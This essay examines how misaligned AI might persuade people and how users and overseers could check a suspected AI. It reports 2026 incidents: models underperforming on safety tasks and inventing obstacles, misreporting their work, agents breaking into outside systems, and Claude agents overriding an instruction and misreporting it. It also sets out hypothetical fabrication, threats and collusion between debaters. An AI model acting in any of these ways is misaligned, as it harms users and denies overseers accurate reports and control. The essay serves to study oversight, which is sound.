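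A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that most people wrongly picture a persuasive AI as a salesman, when they should picture the most competent adviser they have ever had. In the post's example, an AI tells a busy politician that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff says the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, and the politician gets angry emails from constituents about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. But the AI has fabricated the report, and some of the emails are fake. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the AI shows him only the weakest evidence.

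The politician mistakenly counts these as separate sources. Suppose he starts with a 5% belief that the adviser is disloyal, and that each source is twice as likely to suggest disloyalty if the adviser is disloyal than if the adviser is loyal. Six independent sources would raise his belief to 77%. If all six trace back to the same AI, they count as one source, and his belief should rise to about 10%.

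The post adds that an AI may not need to lie, since it can present some evidence and leave out the rest. People who distrust a very capable AI will also work more slowly than those who trust it, and may lose out to them. This pressure would apply even to someone who had correctly guessed the AI's aim. The post assumes bad conditions, in which AI systems do every remote job better than people, are hard for developers to steer, and may collude with each other. It claims only that these systems could persuade people of slightly strange things, such as that an adviser is disloyal.

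### Are AI systems like biased experts?

One respondent to the post compares AI systems to the technical advisers governments already have. These advisers are often somewhat misaligned. For example, they overstate the threats in their own field or have political leanings. They have real influence but are not extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The respondent expects much the same from AI, unless decision-makers can no longer understand the issues even with help from opposing advisers. The respondent also thinks developers will probably control what their systems tell people about the most sensitive questions, such as whether the systems are misaligned.

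The post's defense is that AI would have more reach than any human adviser. A biased expert can rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and the politician who hears him still does most of the work of judging his claims and motives. An AI that summarizes the politician's documents and conversations does part of that judging for him. On this account, the AI's influence comes more from its successes and its control over what people see than from its skill at persuasion.

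The two sides' positions are fairly close. The critic agrees that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems as capable as the post imagines, but calls this a problem of competence rather than persuasion. This distinction matters little to the politician, who acts on the AI's advice either way.

The comparison with experts is reasonable for AI systems about as able as human advisers, but it depends on people knowing an adviser's likely bias, which they may not know for a misaligned AI. Politicians can guess from a general's or an epidemiologist's profession which way he is likely to lean. They know roughly which of his claims to discount, so they can use the rest of his advice, like the listener who can narrow down the sabotaged questions. An AI system advises on everything, and nothing about its role reveals what it might want.

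### What came to light in 2026

Developers can detect behavior that no single user could. A listener would need years to check the 880 answers, but for a company that knows the right answers, they are a small test. In 2026, developers found a good deal of such behavior and published some of their findings.

The closest match to the sabotage example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make AI more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading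 criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others.

The company's automated monitors had not flagged this behavior as misalignment, and in most sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers learned of it because people noticed something odd and compared the two kinds of task. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Even the researchers who measured the behavior still don't know why it happens or whether it came from an aim that differed from theirs. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, has no evidence that the model was being strategic, and thinks it more likely that the model treats such tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them.

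OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the company did not name, and that developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

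This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a potentially profitable product when it finds signs of deception. It is weaker evidence that the model had a hidden aim, because a model may misreport its work only because its training rewarded reports of success. Customers learned about a model they would never use, but nobody told them how often the model they were using misreported its work.

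According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will investigate the cause, keep the same base model and train it with rewards for correct behavior. That could fix the problem. But if the misreporting came from an aim, the training might only teach the model to misreport more convincingly, and its later test results could look the same as if the problem had been fixed.

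Other disclosures concern actions that people outside the companies could see.

- In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- Engadget lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at Australia's Medicare system, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites.
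- Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its own agents took unauthorized actions, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
- In September, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behavior and promised to track misalignment regularly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Some of the models had hidden mistakes or broken rules, as Abdullahi reports in *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (2026).

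These cases make it hard to believe that experts would suspect nothing. But someone noticed all of them, so we can't learn much from them about how many others went unnoticed, or how well a more capable system could hide its aims. In November, Axios reported accounts from more than two dozen people about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, which relays the story, some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to succeed in tricking them. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they saw.

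### Accusations from users and rivals

A rival developer gains customers by showing that a competitor's AI is untrustworthy, and its models may be good at finding the evidence. The forum post gives reasons to doubt this safeguard. A second AI must be able to see the first one's work and have a reason to report a lie, and the two might collude. If they argue in front of a politician, he might trust one of them more, distrust both, or dismiss the episode as an ordinary AI mistake.

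A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI's aims differ from its users'. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), developers had posted for days that Claude, Anthropic's model, was sabotaging their machine-learning work. One of them, who makes pixel-art software, compared two image models. The one he built with Claude's help still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. The code had passed its tests, and he had noticed nothing wrong.

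Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, then asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged his company's code. Neon said that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. According to a timeline Kozloski published from the company's logs, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked to keep every preference unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, two of Claude's helper agents had excluded ethnicity and skin tone, the first labeling ethnicity a "protected trait". A review agent later advised leaving the decision to a person, but another agent deleted the preferences anyway. Claude then reported that it had fixed "two real problems". Keeper estimates that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

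Anthropic denied that Claude sabotages users' work, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle whether Claude does. The pixel-art comparison is a single case, and ordinary bad code would produce the same result. Keeper's timeline, if accurate, shows agents overriding an instruction and misreporting it. A misapplied rule about discrimination and poor coordination between agents could explain this without any intention to harm the company.

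Kozloski's question to Neon was also leading. If Neon would find sabotage in any messy code, its finding gave him no information about this code, just as the car seller's praise gave the buyer none about the car. He could have tested this by giving Neon similar code written by people, without naming the author. A rival's accusation is most useful when it comes with records that others can examine, and Kozloski did publish some.

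The suspicion also had a history. In June, AI researchers had objected to limits on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, that were not visible to them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Fortune, 2026). When a company lets its model hold back without telling users, the model's own misbehavior is harder to recognize, because users who notice poor work can't tell whether it comes from the company's policy, the model's aim or an ordinary mistake.

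### What the public believes

Americans distrusted AI well before the summer's incidents. In a Quinnipiac poll from the spring of 2026, only 21% trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Only 5% thought the organizations developing AI represented their interests. From 2025 to 2026, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. In February, 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026).

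In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% worried that the companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but a poll of 1,277 people can easily produce a difference that small by chance. The poll ended more than a week before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

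Yet people kept using AI. In October, YouGov found that 55% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, Search Engine Journal reports in *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*. The figure was also 55% among the 89% who had at least one concern about using AI, and 61% among those with none. YouGov also found that 48% of Americans lacked trust in AI companies. These polls asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much trust or use changed after the incidents, but they do show that many people who worry about AI use it regularly.

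This can be reasonable because, as in the sabotage example, someone who thinks an assistant is occasionally unreliable or even hostile may still do better with it than without it. In another October poll, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, which suggests that many people see the harms as falling mainly on others (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

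The polls suggest that general distrust of AI is close to common knowledge in the United States, but they don't show that people distrust a particular system because of a particular aim. Most of the concerns in these polls are about companies, jobs, accuracy and hacking, and a person can have all of them while assuming that her chatbot is trying to help. The 33% in the October poll who saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI come closer to fearing a hostile AI, but they may have been thinking of people misusing AI. Even someone who fears a hostile AI in general would not know which of her chatbot's answers to doubt.

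People may still be more careful where the stakes are high. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in mid-October. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. People may be avoiding chatbots on the questions where a hidden aim would do the most damage, although many adults may not have been looking for election information anywhere. Among those who did ask, 71% used a chatbot to check what they had heard or read elsewhere, so they were using it to judge their other sources.

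## What can a suspected AI offer besides its word?

Suppose the town council suspects that its AI adviser wants data centers for reasons of its own. If the members ask, a hostile system would deny it in the same words as an innocent one. A human adviser under suspicion could still try to win them over by making an extra effort, offering a guarantee, showing evidence or submitting to an inspection, but only some of these work for an AI.

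### Effort that costs nothing

When a resident sends the council ten careful pages objecting to a planning application, his effort is evidence that he is sincere, because few people would spend a weekend on an objection they didn't believe in. An AI's ten pages don't provide the same evidence, because it can produce them in a minute whether the case is good or bad.

Employers face the same problem with cover letters. Suppose half of all applicants are serious, and 80% of the serious ones tailor their letter to the job, compared with 20% of the rest. A tailored letter then raises the employer's belief that an applicant is serious from 50% to 80%. If a writing tool increases those shares to 95% and 85%, a tailored letter raises the employer's belief only to 53%.

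In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave some members a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined about five million letters from before and after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It fell more among employers who had recently hired for similar work, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers therefore seem to have relied less on letters, to the disadvantage of applicants who still wrote their own. They gave more weight to applicants' records on the site, which favors established workers over newcomers.

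Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or pay, though employers could still have been hiring different people.

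People in conversation with an AI have less to go on than employers, who read many applications and later see how the work turns out. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money while a partner argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either a person with a bonus for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a person. An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction, which takes a model no extra effort. But Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not, which suggests that people can learn to discount confident text.

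A guarantee such as the car seller's warranty is harder to fake, but somebody has to pay for it, and an AI usually has no money of its own to lose. Its developer could promise to compensate the council for bad advice. That would show that the developer trusts the system, but a developer the system had deceived would offer the same guarantee.

### Work that a reader can check

A suspected AI can offer a proof, which readers don't have to take on trust if they can check every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

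The other results need human referees. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and that it revised 14 others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians might need months or years to review the major claims, and that the panel OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

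Even with a Lean proof, a reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the English one says, and that the result is new and matters. The computer confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions other people had already published. A Lean check would not have caught this, because the false claim was about who had solved the problems.

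Code is harder to check than a proof because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. If a hostile programmer hides a flaw that shows up for one input in a million, a thousand random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

The council can also check predictions once they come due. If the AI forecasts the town's tax receipts every month, the members will know after a few years how accurate those forecasts are. They will know less about whether to trust it on a single large decision, since a patient, hostile AI would forecast accurately until then.

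Strategic advice is difficult to check even afterwards. If the AI tells the council to outbid a neighboring town for a large employer and the council does, members will see what happens but not what would have happened otherwise. Moral advice may not be testable by results at all. If the AI recommends closing a library to pay for home care, no later event will show whether that was right. A member can check that the recommendation follows from its premises, but the adviser chose those premises, and they are usually what people disagree about.

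The members can still check parts of the AI's case themselves. They can look up how much water similar data centers use and how many people work there, then decide whether the jobs are worth the water. The AI keeps some influence through the questions it raises, but the members no longer depend on it for the answers.

### Outside examiners

The council can't inspect how a company trained its AI adviser, but it could rely on an examiner who can. That examiner needs to see enough of the training to judge it, be free to report the findings and have no stake in the result.

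An honest test can still leave unanswered the question that worries the council. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, mainly to learn how much it might speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access and states that it did not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties (METR, 2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, as saying it is "very difficult" to make such results informative beyond the settings tested.

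On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators with this access can study how a company trains its models and how the models behave in everyday work, where a model may have less reason to suspect a test.

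Both companies have since started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | What the company controls |
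|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic since October | Six people see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI since November | Six people study for four months whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can withhold some information and selects the staff they may talk to, but Apollo may publicly explain these limits |
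| Transluce, at OpenAI since November | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | OpenAI decides what to approve |

METR and Goodfire, a research company, will also examine OpenAI's models. Critics say that OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but agrees that it falls short. Mother Jones is harsher, but it discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

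An examiner can have a conflict of interest too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Accenture's position is similar to that of the analysts who rated shares their own bank was selling. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against combining such roles.

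Some reviews have gone against the companies. In October METR reported that two researchers, one of them from Redwood, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. In November it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such findings are more convincing than praise, just as a newspaper's endorsement of a Republican is more convincing when the paper leans left.

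A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company has an ordinary commercial reason to keep such material secret, so readers can't treat the gaps as bad news in the way the theory of unravelling suggests. But METR had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

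### Setting one AI against another

Examiners increasingly need AI themselves. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had too much material to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they called the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers.

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. As with the roofer and the insurer's inspector, each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one over three rounds, and judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. For comparison,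 some judges questioned a single copy defending one of the statements.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The single adviser did not help, as the theory predicts for a speaker who may be arguing for either side. Debate helped people, although 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. If a verdict on the used car were that reliable, it would raise the buyer's belief from 50% to 57.6%, which is still below the 60% she needs. A verdict as reliable as the weighted vote would be enough. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but other weak AI judges mostly gained little.

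An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did. The gains were largest among people who already held mainstream beliefs, who presumably needed the least correction. With debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

In a 2026 experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, training models to debate before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to trick the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes tests of four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

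Debaters could also collude. If the council's adviser has a hidden aim, a second copy of the adviser probably shares it. The two could argue fiercely about whether a data center belongs north or south of the town without either mentioning that the town doesn't need one. The council would learn which site is better, just as the buyer learned which product was better from a salesman who earned the same commission on both.

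Using systems from different companies reduces this risk, although models trained on similar text may share some biases. The council can also prevent the debaters from communicating outside the debate and ask them some questions whose answers it already knows.

### Offers and threats

An AI can influence people by changing what they get as well as what they believe. Suppose a town council thinks a data center would cost the town $3 million more than it brings in. An AI that controls some money, or acts for a company that does, offers the town $4 million in advance. The council members can distrust everything the AI says and still gain the town $1 million by approving the data center, as long as the payment has already arrived and the $3 million estimate did not come from the AI.

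An AI gains similar influence by doing useful work. Suppose it runs the town's payroll and water system, which saves the council $2 million a year, and the council would need two years to replace it. If the council refused a demand and the AI stopped working, the town could lose $4 million in savings. The AI can demand more as the council gains more from its work, even if the members distrust it.

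A threat doesn't require goodwill either, and people may believe it more readily from a hostile speaker. But for the threat to work, they must also believe that giving in will prevent the harm. Suppose approving the data center would cost the town $3 million, and the AI threatens to do $20 million of damage if the council refuses. If the members think there is a 40% chance that it would carry out the threat, refusing costs the town $8 million on average. If they think there is a 10% chance that it would do the damage even after they approved, approving costs an average of 3 + 0.1 × 20 = $5 million, and they should approve. If that chance is 30%, approving costs $9 million, and they should refuse.

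A threat depends on an implied promise not to attack those who comply, and a promise is cheap talk unless something makes the speaker keep it. If the AI promised to pay the $4 million once the council approved the data center, it would have no reason to pay after the approval was final. A court can hold a company to its contract, but an AI has no legal standing of its own and can't be sued.

The council can reduce the risk by asking a bank to hold the money, or by selling its approval in ten stages and taking $400,000 before each one. The AI can then lose at most one payment if the council backs out, and the town is never owed anything. But a bank can't protect the money from an AI that can break into its computers, and some of OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organizations' systems in 2026.
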